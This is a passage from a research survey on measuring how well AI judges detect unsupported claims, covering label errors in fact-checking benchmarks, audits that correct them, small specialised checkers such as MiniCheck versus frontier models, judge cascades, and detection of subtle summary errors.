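Because the audited sample has equal numbers of supported and unsupported labels, the same ceiling applies to balanced accuracy. The coin toss is a simplifying assumption. A judge could reach at most 93% if it agreed with the original label on every ambiguous claim, and at most 84% if it always disagreed. Judging by the table above, current general-purpose models are closer to always disagreeing.

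The true ceiling could be lower. The audit only examined labels that at least one model had disputed, so it missed any error that all four models shared with the annotators. It also first filtered out claims that were unclear out of context. In a separate trial, this filter rejected 63 of 100 claims from ExpertQA and 85 of 100 from RAGTruth. Seo and colleagues had set it to reject anything doubtful, so many of those claims may be fine, but the full benchmarks probably contain more ambiguity than the sample. They warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original datasets.

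The ceiling also varies by dataset. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, at least 14 of the 94 labels were wrong and 12 were ambiguous, which puts the ceiling at 79% or lower. GauntletScore's 76.5% on that dataset looked unremarkable but may be close to the limit.

For an imperfect judge, let *a* be its true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the verdict and the label can each take only two values, they match when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured score is

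$$s=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=a+e-2ae$$

If ambiguous labels are right half the time, half of them count as errors, so the audit's figures give *e* = 6.7% + 4.5%, or about 11.2%.

| True accuracy | Score with 6.7% wrong labels | Score with 11.2% | Score with 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.3% | 88.8% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 89.0% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 71.0% |
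| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Random label errors move every judge's score towards 50% and shrink the differences between judges by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the label error rate. At an error rate of 11.2%, a true gap of five points shrinks to less than four.

Inverting the formula turns the top score on LLM-AggreFact, about 79.5%, into an estimated true accuracy of about 88%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the audited sample is typical of the whole benchmark and that the labels are wrong at random.

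### Label errors that are not random

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that second assumption fails. They had reason to worry about labels. TRIVIA+ annotators were each right 77% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators who agreed would be right at least 92% of the time. They were actually right 89% of the time, which suggests that people tend to misread the same sentences. Adding more annotators doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

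The researchers scored the same detectors against the final TRIVIA+ labels and against four deliberately degraded versions. One version used labels written by an AI judge, which were 74.9% accurate. In each of the other three, 15% of the labels were wrong. For the first of these, the researchers took the wrong labels from a few human annotators whom the majority had overruled. For the second, they took them from overruled annotators across the whole team, and for the third, they flipped labels at random. The table gives plain accuracy for a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model with three worked examples, and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B.

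| Test labels | Prompted | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 74.9% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| Written by an AI judge | – | 93.0% | 68.5% |
| Overruled labels from a few annotators | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Overruled labels from the whole team | 70.7% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Flipped at random | 66.4% | 65.6% | 60.5% |

With random label flips, the formula predicts scores of 67.4% for the first judge and 66.7% for the second, about a point above the measured scores. The fine-tuned model's score fell further than predicted, possibly because the researchers chose its cut-off to suit the test labels and the noise moved the cut-off.

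Human labeling errors lowered scores much less than random ones. Randomly flipping labels lowered the prompted judge's score by 8.5 points, while the same amount of noise from a few overruled annotators lowered it by 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that people mislabel the hard cases, which the judge often gets wrong too, so wrong labels add about as many points to its score as they remove. If the errors in LLM-AggreFact are similar, the estimate of 88% for the best judges is too high.

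Labels from an AI judge had the opposite effect on the measured scores of a similar judge. The measured accuracy of Claude with examples rose from 74% to 93%, and its F1 from 0.69 to 0.93. If its errors had been independent of the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy would have fallen to about 62%. The labels have exactly the same accuracy as the prompted Claude judge, so they are probably that judge's verdicts, which means Claude with examples was scored against the output of a nearly identical judge.

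This effect was less general than it looks from F1 alone. The fine-tuned model's F1 also rose, from 0.66 to 0.71, but its accuracy fell by four points. The AI judge flagged about 47% of the answers, while people considered 35% unfaithful, and that higher share by itself raises F1.

### Models that propose corrections

Audits carry a milder version of the same problem, since a model that helps correct the answer key may then do well on it. Such audits go back at least to 2023, when Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, examined 101 news summaries in AggreFact that were labelled consistent but that GPT-4 judged inconsistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, so at least 6% of the dataset was mislabelled. They didn't check the summaries where GPT-4 had raised no objection.

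Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, made this into a full procedure in which models look for errors first and people settle the disputes. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read 235 news summaries from the QAGS-C dataset and 1,600 from SummEval. Each model quoted the first unsupported words it found and gave a reason, or answered "none". Two authors then reviewed all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval. They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones, and discussed the rest.

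The reviewers changed 22 of the 235 labels in QAGS-C, or 9.4%. Against the new labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller and less certain, because the researchers read 100 of the disputes and assumed the other 142 would turn out similarly.

These gains are hard to trust. The reviewers could see the old label and both models' reasons while they decided. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was settled by a majority of five votes, two of which came from the models being tested. Judging by the published percentages, the reviewers accepted 72 of the 78 errors that a model had pointed out in summaries labelled as error-free. When a model had found no error in a summary labelled as faulty, they agreed with it in only 28 of 63 cases. This difference could arise because a quoted error is easier to verify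 than the absence of one, but the models' specific, reasoned claims of error may also have swayed the reviewers.

In other annotation tasks, seeing a model's suggestions can strongly influence people's labels. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that experts annotating transcripts agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, who readily adopted a model's suggestions and felt more confident but did not work faster. Scoring models against the resulting labels raised F1 by as much as 0.56 on some categories. Those tasks were subjective, so suggestions probably influence annotators less when they can check a claim against a document.

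An obvious safeguard is to hide the model's opinion from the people rechecking the labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using 640 examples from four datasets on factual consistency. The combined answer of four models, each run with four prompts, differed from the original label in 17.5% to 39.4% of examples, depending on the dataset. Two of the authors then rated those examples in random order, without seeing the original label or the models' answer. They still found that 6.2% to 21.2% of all the labels were wrong, and correcting these raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

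| Audit | Disputed labels reviewed | Could reviewers see the model's reasoning? | Original label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | 101 | yes | 79% |
| Nahum and colleagues | about 180 | no | about 46% |
| Seo and colleagues | 344 | yes | 34%, with another 46% ambiguous |
| Atasoy and colleagues, QAGS-C | 41 | yes | 54% |
| Atasoy and colleagues, SummEval | 100 | yes | 78% |

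The datasets and models differ too much for this table to isolate the effect of hiding the model's reasoning. But the blind review shows that wrong labels are common even when nobody is influencing the reviewers. Seo and colleagues' figure is probably low largely because they offered a third option, "ambiguous", which a half-persuaded reader can choose.

Reviewing only the labels that a model disputes need not distort its score much. If reviewers always decide correctly, the only errors left in the key are those that the model shared with the annotators. If the model's mistakes are also independent of the annotators', its score becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*e*, where *a* is its true accuracy and *e* is the share of labels that were wrong before review. A judge with 90% true accuracy would score 90.7% if 6.7% of the labels were wrong, which is less than a point too high. The bias becomes serious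 if models and annotators tend to make the same mistakes, or if reviewers are swayed by a model's confident explanation.

As another precaution, Seo and colleagues excluded from their ranking the four models whose verdicts had contradicted the labels. They kept closely related models, including o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. But the Qwen models, which were not related to any of the four, gained about as much from the clean-up as o1 did (roughly 12 points each), so there is little sign that the corrections favoured particular model families. The corrections may still favour large language models in general over a specialised fact-checker.

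The audits also changed labels in different directions. Seo and colleagues mostly changed labels from unsupported to supported. Atasoy and colleagues did the reverse, which raised the share of summaries labeled faulty in QAGS-C from 51.9% to 56.2%. The instructions given to the models may explain much of this difference. One set of models accepted anything the document strongly implied, while the other had to look for any information that the article didn't support. Corrected labels partly reflect the standard of whoever corrected them, and a judge that follows a different standard will lose points.

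One way to avoid the selection problem is to re-annotate everything, as Yu and colleagues did with RAGTruth's test responses. They also built a detector, which had the best F1 on their own labels, at 0.845 against 0.724 for the nearest rival. Its lead was larger, at 0.776 against 0.424, on the 408 responses that an earlier project had re-annotated, which suggests that the detector didn't lead just because it was tested on its makers' own labels.

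### Labels checked by running code

In programming, running the code can settle some of these disputes. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven programming languages. Each pair has a correct completion, taken from a public repository, and a false one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced a single element with a plausible but invented method, parameter, variable or imported package. The researchers ran both versions and kept a pair only if the correct one worked and the false one failed with the kind of error they expected.

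Three software engineers then reviewed the 1,957 pairs that had passed. They rejected 6 and edited the false completion in another 207, mostly to make it more plausible or fix small flaws. The researchers ran the edited versions again, and all still failed as intended.

Eight judges saw each completion separately and accepted or rejected it. The main score is the share of pairs on which a judge accepts the correct completion and rejects the false one, so random guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 92.1%. It accepted 98.2% of the correct completions and rejected 93.8% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 96%. GPT-5.2-Codex got both right on 88.2% of pairs and GPT-4o mini on 52.3%. Invented packages were the hardest category for five of the eight judges, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 83.4% on those, because spotting them depends on knowing which packages exist.

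A balanced accuracy of 96% is far above anything on LLM-AggreFact, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to label quality alone. A better comparison uses the same judge before and after the labels were verified. Early in the project, GPT-5.2-Codex judged about 40,000 pairs whose labels nobody had checked.

| Invented element | Both right, unchecked labels | Both right, verified labels |
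|---|---|---|
| Package | 56% | 75.4% |
| Parameter | 65% | 87.2% |
| Method | 77% | 92.7% |
| Variable | 90% | 96.2% |

The scores rose even though the researchers had since favoured pairs that fooled at least one of four judges, including this one. Erfanian and colleagues point out that some of the "false" completions in the early set may have been valid code, in which case a judge was marked wrong for correctly accepting them. But verification also removed files that depend on other files in the same project. A judge can't see those other files, so the remaining pairs may have been easier in that respect.

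Running the code can only confirm errors that make a program fail in a predictable way, such as a reference to a package that doesn't exist. The researchers left out faulty logic, outdated functions and results that are off by one, because checking these would require project-specific tests or human opinion. Most claims in a summary or an answer can't be checked by a program either. For example, a program can't determine whether a company that called its tweet a joke has apologised.

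## Can small specialised fact-checkers match frontier models?

Since 2024, small specialised fact-checkers have roughly matched frontier models on claims that can be checked against one short document, often at less than a hundredth of the cost. They do worse on claims that require several steps of reasoning and on instructions spread over a long conversation, and some miss far more of the errors in text from stronger models. Judges with equal average scores often make opposite mistakes, so the better choice depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm would do more harm.

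### How MiniCheck makes its own training data

Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 write much of the training data for *MiniCheck* because natural errors are expensive to collect. They wanted to teach a small model to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences.

Their first method, claim-to-document generation, starts with a claim and builds documents around it. The researchers took about 400 claims from Wikipedia. One claim was that more than 5,000 people from a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000.

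1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Here there are two: more than 5,000 people are staying at the stadium, and the stadium holds 3,000.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the second fact, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other says that a renovation doubled its capacity.
3. GPT-4 turns all the sentences into a short news article, without stating any conclusions. The article never mentions the number 3,000, so a reader has to work it out.
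4. GPT-4 writes more articles, each based on the same list with one sentence missing. Without the renovation, nothing shows that the stadium holds 3,000, and the claim loses its support.
5. The researchers pair every article with each fact alone and with the facts combined.

Four of the resulting articles give these labels:

| What the article leaves out | "5,000 people are staying there" | "It holds 3,000" | Whole claim |
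|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | supported | supported | supported |
| The number of people | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| The renovation | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| The old capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

The same claim is supported by one article and unsupported by another that looks almost identical. A model has to check the article for each fact, because it can't get these examples right by judging the claim's length or style, as a detector can with HaluEval.

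The method also gets a lot of data out of each claim. A claim with *l* facts can produce up to

$$(2l+1)(2^l-1)$$

labelled pairs, because there are 2*l* + 1 articles and 2<sup>*l*</sup> − 1 combinations of facts. That is 15 pairs for two facts and 49 for three. The real yield is lower. GPT-4 checked whether each shortened article had really lost its support, and 53% of them still supported the claim, usually because another sentence gave the missing information away. The researchers threw those out.

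The second method, document-to-claim generation, starts with about 300 real news articles. The researchers cut each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence of at most 15 words. They removed one sentence at a time from each part and had GPT-4 check which facts in the summary still had support. They also checked each summary against the other two parts of the article. In one example, the summarised part and the opening of the article both support the claim that delays could cost the 2024 box office $500 million, but the last part does not. These examples train the model on text that people wrote.

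Each method produced about 7,000 synthetic examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an existing dataset for deciding whether one text follows from another, and fine-tuned Flan-T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters. The model averaged 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 59.9% without the synthetic examples. AlignScore, the best earlier fact-checker in the comparison, scored 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples.

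The researchers also tried a simpler method, just asking GPT-4 to insert errors into correct summaries, but the model they trained on the results did worse than chance on held-out examples from the claim-to-document method. The more careful method also produces noisy labels. When three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand, the automatic labels agreed with their joint verdict on only about 79%, though the model trained on them evidently still learned a lot.

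GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the same test, 0.6 points higher than MiniCheck. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4, about 450 times the $0.24 it cost with MiniCheck. The $0.24 covers 18 minutes' rental of one graphics processor.

### Checking a claim whole or in pieces

*MiniCheck* tested whether judges do better when they check each fact in a claim separately, since they may overlook something in a sentence with several facts. It split claims into facts, usually two to four, and accepted a claim only if the judge accepted all of them. This raised GPT-4's average only slightly, from 75.3% to 75.6%, and doubled its cost to $212. The small MiniCheck model's average fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

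MiniCheck has less to gain from splitting claims into separate facts, because its training already teaches it to look for every fact. Splitting also makes any judge stricter, because each fact in a claim is another chance for a false alarm, just as each claim in a response is. But it also lets the judge examine each fact more closely, which improves results on some datasets. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 5.6 points on ClaimVerify, which contains sentences from AI search engines, but lowered it by 2.8 on the Wikipedia statements in WiCE.

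For GPT-4, combining claims was more useful than splitting them. Asking for verdicts on every sentence of a summary at once cut the cost of checking the meeting and interview summaries from $16.70 to $6.72, and changed the scores by less than a point.

Splitting text into separate facts can also remove context. For example, the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, might become "France has a population of 64.5 million". This drops the date and the exclusion, which both affect whether the claim is true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps such conditions attached to the fact they modify. It tests this approach on ClearFacts, the cleaned dataset from Seo and colleagues' audit, using two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

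| Method | Qwen3.5-397B, F1 | Qwen3.5-122B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, with worked examples in the prompt | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua (facts with their conditions) | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore (self-contained sentences) | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker (bare facts) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Keeping the conditions when splitting a claim helps, but checking the whole claim still works at least as well. TriQua falls short mainly by rejecting supported claims, because it rejects a claim if any one piece fails. The researchers read 50 of the errors it made with the smaller model and attributed most of them to this strictness or to wrong and ambiguous labels in the data.

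ClearFacts supplies the evidence for each claim, which favours the direct method. A judge that has to search for evidence may find better documents by searching for one fact at a time. Splitting is also useful for scoring a long text by the share of its facts that are right. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with scores based on human labels. Cutting a long summary into sentences also seems to have helped GauntletScore on AggreFact-CNN.

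### Small checkers that reason first

MiniCheck returns only a score, but some newer small checkers write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained one with a billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 3. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation and a verdict for each of the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development data, and the researchers kept the 24,100 whose verdict matched the human label.

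ThinknCheck, which was trained on claims with explanations, scores 78.1% on the test data, slightly above the 77.4% of MiniCheck-7B, which is seven times as large. The same model scored 55.7% before training and only 57.5% after training on the same claims without the explanations. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its score to 51.4%.

Both comparisons are weaker than they look. ThinknCheck was trained on data from the same datasets as the test, labelled by the same annotators, while Bespoke Labs kept those datasets out of MiniCheck-7B's training data. Detectors trained on RAGTruth had a similar advantage when tested on RAGTruth, but not on other data.

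ThinknCheck's drop to 57.5% without reasoning probably exaggerates how much reasoning matters. The original MiniCheck is smaller and scores 74.7% without writing out any reasoning. The version of ThinknCheck without reasoning also had a balanced accuracy of 21.7% on a set of scientific claims, where guessing gives 50%. A model that had failed to learn the task would score close to 50%, so something else probably went wrong. For example, many of its outputs may not have been valid verdicts. Seo and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter checker that could either reason first or answer directly, and it scored about the same both ways.

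HalluGuard, from Bergeron and colleagues, is a fairer test of what a small reasoning model can do, because its training claims were synthetic and did not come from the benchmark. The four-billion-parameter model scores 75.7%, about the same as GPT-4o's 75.9%. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, already scored 73.8%, so the training added about two points.

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts in the right format instead of showing it explanations to imitate. Reinforcement learning on the untrained Gemma model produced a score of 52.6%. On a model that had already learned from the explanations, it produced 74.2%, about four points below ThinknCheck. The model had drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording.

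### Equal scores, opposite mistakes

The decision models at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard are small only compared with frontier models. At least three of the top five have 27 billion parameters.

Hobbs and Hinson compared the three unnamed models inside GauntletScore on 2,992 of the benchmark's claims. The last row shows the combined system.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
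|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The frontier model scores about the same as decision model A and the leaderboard's best published average of 79.5%, since a one-point gap is about as large as the margin of error for a sample of this size. But it catches about 12 more of every 100 unsupported claims than decision model A does, and wrongly rejects about 10 more of every 100 supported ones.

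The contrast is sharper on RAGTruth's whole responses, where Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol tied in the test by Liu and colleagues. Decider missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

A simple cost calculation shows which to prefer. Let *π* be the share of responses with an error, *m* the judge's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. If a missed error costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, the expected cost per response is

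$$K=\pi\,m\,M+(1-\pi)\,f\,A$$

Switching from Decider to GPT-6 Sol lowers the miss rate by 25.6 points and raises the false-alarm rate by the same 25.6 points, as it must when two judges have equal balanced accuracy. The 25.6 cancels out, and GPT-6 Sol is the better choice only if

$$\frac{M}{A}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 10% of responses contain an error, a miss has to be more than nine times as costly as a false alarm. If 2% do, it has to be more than 49 times as costly. A hospital checking discharge summaries might well accept those odds, but a company that checks routine product descriptions probably wouldn't. (If many of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms are errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, the calculation tilts towards it.)

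Users who want a different balance can move a decision model's cut-off. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested this on benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including hallucination. Jev ranked the responses well, with a median AUROC of 0.886 on the 31 benchmarks where they asked it a plain yes/no question. But its average probability often didn't match the actual share of bad responses, so no single cut-off suited every benchmark. They suggest setting the cut-off with ten labelled examples from the task. That helped where Jev had been flagging too few responses, though it slightly lowered F1 on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

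GPT-6 Sol can also output a probability, but its probabilities are harder to use this way. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 90%, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. For four of the five decision models, only 10% to 30% of errors had confidence that high.

### Where frontier judges still lead

The tie on RAGTruth conceals large differences between kinds of text. The table gives balanced accuracy, from the breakdown that Liu and colleagues published.

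| RAGTruth responses | Perplexity Decider | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 2 models | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Written by Mistral 7B | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Answers to questions | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| News summaries | 72% | 74% | 82% |
| Business overviews | 86% | 82% | 79% |

Decider is barely better than guessing on responses from the two GPT models, the strongest of the models that produced the dataset's responses. Those two made few errors, so the 54% probably rests on about a hundred bad responses, but a gap of 26 points is too large to be due to chance. If the pattern holds for newer models, Decider's tie with GPT-6 Sol depends on most of RAGTruth's errors coming from weak models. The ten-point gap on summaries also matters, because summaries are among the things people most often want checked.

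Liu and colleagues ran the same judges on other kinds of error. For logical errors, they used 891 documents, about half of which contained a planted self-contradiction, and 755 pieces of step-by-step reasoning. For instruction errors, they used 2,294 responses that had to meet explicit requirements, such as containing no spaces. On factual errors with no source document, the best decision models came within three points of GPT-6 Sol or slightly beat it.

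| Judge | Source-based errors | Logical errors | Instruction errors | Cost of all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 77.1% | 78.9% | $23.96 |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 73.3% | 71.1% | $0.17 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 69.0% | 61.8% | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% | $0.86 |
| Clef | 68.2% | 61.3% | 64.5% | $2.13 |
| d1 | 75.8% | 58.5% | 62.5% | $0.34 |

Decider is the best decision model on logical errors. It trails GPT-6 Sol by 3.9 points overall, but that gap depends on how the two datasets are combined. GPT-6 Sol leads by 2.7 points on the documents, and Decider leads by 2.0 on the reasoning steps. The combined gap is larger than either because most of the contradictions are in the documents, where GPT-6 Sol catches more, and most of the clean examples are in the reasoning steps, where it raises fewer false alarms than on the documents. When the two datasets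 are weighted equally, the judges are almost level, with GPT-6 Sol at 71.5% and Decider at 71.1%. Neither is good at spotting contradictions in reasoning that doesn't involve arithmetic. GPT-6 Sol scored between 48% and 61% on the three sets of that kind.

The gap of 7.8 points on instruction errors is more convincing. It is smallest when the instructions are all in one message, where GPT-6 Sol scores 79% and Decider 77%. It is wider when they are spread over several turns of a conversation (72% and 63%), and widest when they are in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model (85% and 68%).

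The other decision models make very different mistakes on this task. Jev wrongly flags 56% of the responses that followed their instructions, and GPT-6 Luna wrongly flags 89%. Although Jev is far too strict here, it is too lenient on contradictions, missing 49% of those in the documents and 81% of those in the reasoning steps.

Claims that require several steps of reasoning are also hard to check when a source is available. Seo and colleagues broke down their results on the cleaned data by source dataset, including CoverBench, which contains tables, and Hover, whose claims draw on multiple articles. The general-purpose models in the table had nine worked examples in their prompts.

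| Judge | LLM-AggreFact part, macro-F1 | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| 8B model trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| The same, with multi-step examples | 81.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck-7B trails o1 by only 3.4 points on the first part, but by 10 points on Hover and 16 on CoverBench. The cleaned labels may favour general-purpose models, but such a bias is unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger on Hover and CoverBench.

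The worked examples also raised o1's overall score from 85.4 to 88.7 and helped all but one of the general-purpose models. Most published comparisons, including those in *MiniCheck*, give the frontier judge only an instruction, without examples, which probably makes the small checkers look closer to frontier models than they are.

The last row shows that part of the weakness comes from the training data. Seo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B take a fact from a Wikipedia page, ask a question about it, answer the question from another page, and repeat. Llama then wrote a claim that needed all of these pages. To create unsupported claims, they removed some of the pages or changed a detail. Adding 25,200 such examples raised the small model's score by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover without hurting it elsewhere. On Hover, that put it above the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

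Small checkers do even worse on arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right answer and half with a plausible wrong one. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, both close to chance. Training on a few hundred examples of this kind, along with some scientific claims, raised ThinknCheck's score to 61.0%.

### Cascades and panels

If a cheap judge's errors are concentrated among its uncertain verdicts, another judge can take over just those cases, an arrangement called a cascade. Liu and colleagues built cascades entirely from decision models. The best model for a given task judges every item and passes the ones it is least confident about to the second-best, which can pass some on to a third. For RAGTruth, the best setting had Decider pass 20% of the responses to Jev and did not use the third model.

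This cascade reached 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-6 Sol, at 1.25% of the price. But the researchers chose the best of 36 settings using the same items they reported results on, and they warn that this makes the result optimistic. When they chose the settings on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the rest, the cascade scored 84.2%. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol was then 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.2, so the lead may not be real. The gain over Decider alone was also 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.8, which excludes zero. Even in this stricter test, the researchers had used the full data to choose the models and their order.

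Cascades didn't help with the other two kinds of error. For logical errors, the best setting passed no items to the second judge. For instruction errors, the gain in the stricter test was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. A cascade needs a first judge whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and a second judge that does better on those items. Confidence was least informative on instruction errors, and on logical errors the decision models tended to be wrong about the same items.

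A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the cascade on every task. It also did worse than the best single model on all three kinds of error in the table, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

More elaborate panels have a mixed record too. GauntletScore sends about four in five claims to the frontier model and beats that model alone by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. When its two decision models were both confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, and these claims made up 20% of the full test set. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models that scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at roughly 1/64 of the price. They add a warning from do Rosario and Atef, who had Jev pass its uncertain claims to a frontier model. On 495 claims, the savings came from how many claims Jev judged itself,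 not from how well its confidence identified the hard ones.

Choosing the judge by task looks more promising than using one arrangement for everything. The costs and scores that Liu and colleagues report for their 6,615 source-based, logical and instruction items allow a rough comparison, using the cascade's score from the stricter test:

| Arrangement | Total cost | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
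| Decider for everything | $0.17 | 75.7% |
| Cascade for sources, Decider for logic, GPT-6 Sol for instructions | $8.68 | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol for everything | $23.96 | 79.6% |
| Cascade for sources, GPT-6 Sol for the other two | $13.13 | 80.1% |

The last arrangement is about as accurate as using GPT-6 Sol throughout and costs a little over half as much. Sending single-message instructions to Decider would save more, since the two judges differ by only two points on those. A frontier judge with worked examples in its prompt should handle claims that depend on tables or on several documents. It should also handle source checks on text from a strong model, unless the cheap judge has first performed well on a labelled sample of that model's errors.

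## How much does detection fall as errors become more subtle?

Judges catch fewer errors as the errors become more subtle, but the size of the drop depends on what "subtle" means. On a set of medical answers, GPT-4o caught an estimated 94% of the easiest errors and 59% of the hardest without access to the source. With the source, it caught nearly all of the easiest and about 76% of the hardest. The kind of error can matter even more. In another test, GPT-4o missed hardly any altered facts or invented details but missed 60% of the errors that reversed the order of two events. One well-known benchmark reports scores close to 50%, but it uses articles chosen because detectors disagreed on them, which can by itself push a good judge's score towards chance.

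### Five meanings of "subtle"

Suppose a (fictional) news article contains this sentence:

> The council expects the bridge to reopen in May, once engineers have tested the new cables.

Four summaries get it wrong, each less obviously than the one before.

| Summary | Error |
|---|---|
| The council has decided to demolish the bridge. | Contradicts the whole sentence |
| The council expects the bridge to reopen in March, once engineers have tested the new cables. | Wrong month |
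| The council expects the bridge to reopen in May, so that engineers can test the new cables. | Wrong order of events |
| The bridge will reopen in May, once engineers have tested the new cables. | Turns an expectation into a fact |

Researchers measure subtlety in at least five ways, which would rank these errors differently. The wrong month is the most subtle by size of edit because it changes a single word, though anyone who looks up the month will find the mistake. The last summary is the most subtle by closeness in meaning to the truth, and some annotators would let it pass. The wrong order of events ranks high by the amount of inference needed to expose it, since the judge has to work out which event comes first.

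Other researchers sort errors by type, without deciding in advance which types are subtle, and see which ones judges miss. The remaining way to measure subtlety is to count how many judges miss an error. This requires no theory of what makes an error hard to detect, but it is partly circular, because judges are bound to score badly on errors chosen because judges missed them.

### Small edits to accurate summaries

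Laban and colleagues built the SummEdits benchmark in 2023 to test the detection of errors introduced by small edits. An annotator first confirmed that a summary was accurate. ChatGPT then wrote many lightly edited versions of it, and the same annotator marked each one as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

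Many of the edits are harmless, such as replacing "novel" with "new", so a judge can't do well just by detecting edits. Others change the meaning by altering only a few words. For example, one edit to a summary of a Shakespeare scene turns an alliance with the Volscians that endangers Rome into an alliance with the Romans that endangers the Volscians. The benchmark has 6,348 summaries from ten domains, including news, US bills and sales calls. Annotators agreed on the labels unusually well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

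On the subtler errors, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people. ChatGPT reached 71.3%, and SummaC, an older specialised fact-checker, reached 58.8%. On an earlier set of errors, in which simple rules swapped names, dates, numbers and pronouns or negated a sentence, SummaC had scored 96.8% and GPT-4 91.3%. SummaC's score was therefore 38 points lower on the subtler errors, while GPT-4's was about 9 points lower. The two sets also use different texts, but Laban and colleagues suspect that the specialised models had learned the quirks of the simpler errors.

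GPT-4's mistakes on SummEdits came mostly from failing to detect the altered detail. When the researchers also gave it the original, accurate summary, its score rose to 88.9%, close to the human level. It could then compare the two versions and only had to judge whether the change introduced an error.

ChatGPT often made several changes to a summary at once. Laban and colleagues sorted the changes into four types (altered entities, antonyms, added facts and negations) and grouped the faulty summaries by how many types each contained, which allows a comparison of detection within the benchmark.

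| Types of edit in the faulty summary | GPT-4 | Average of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 74.1% |

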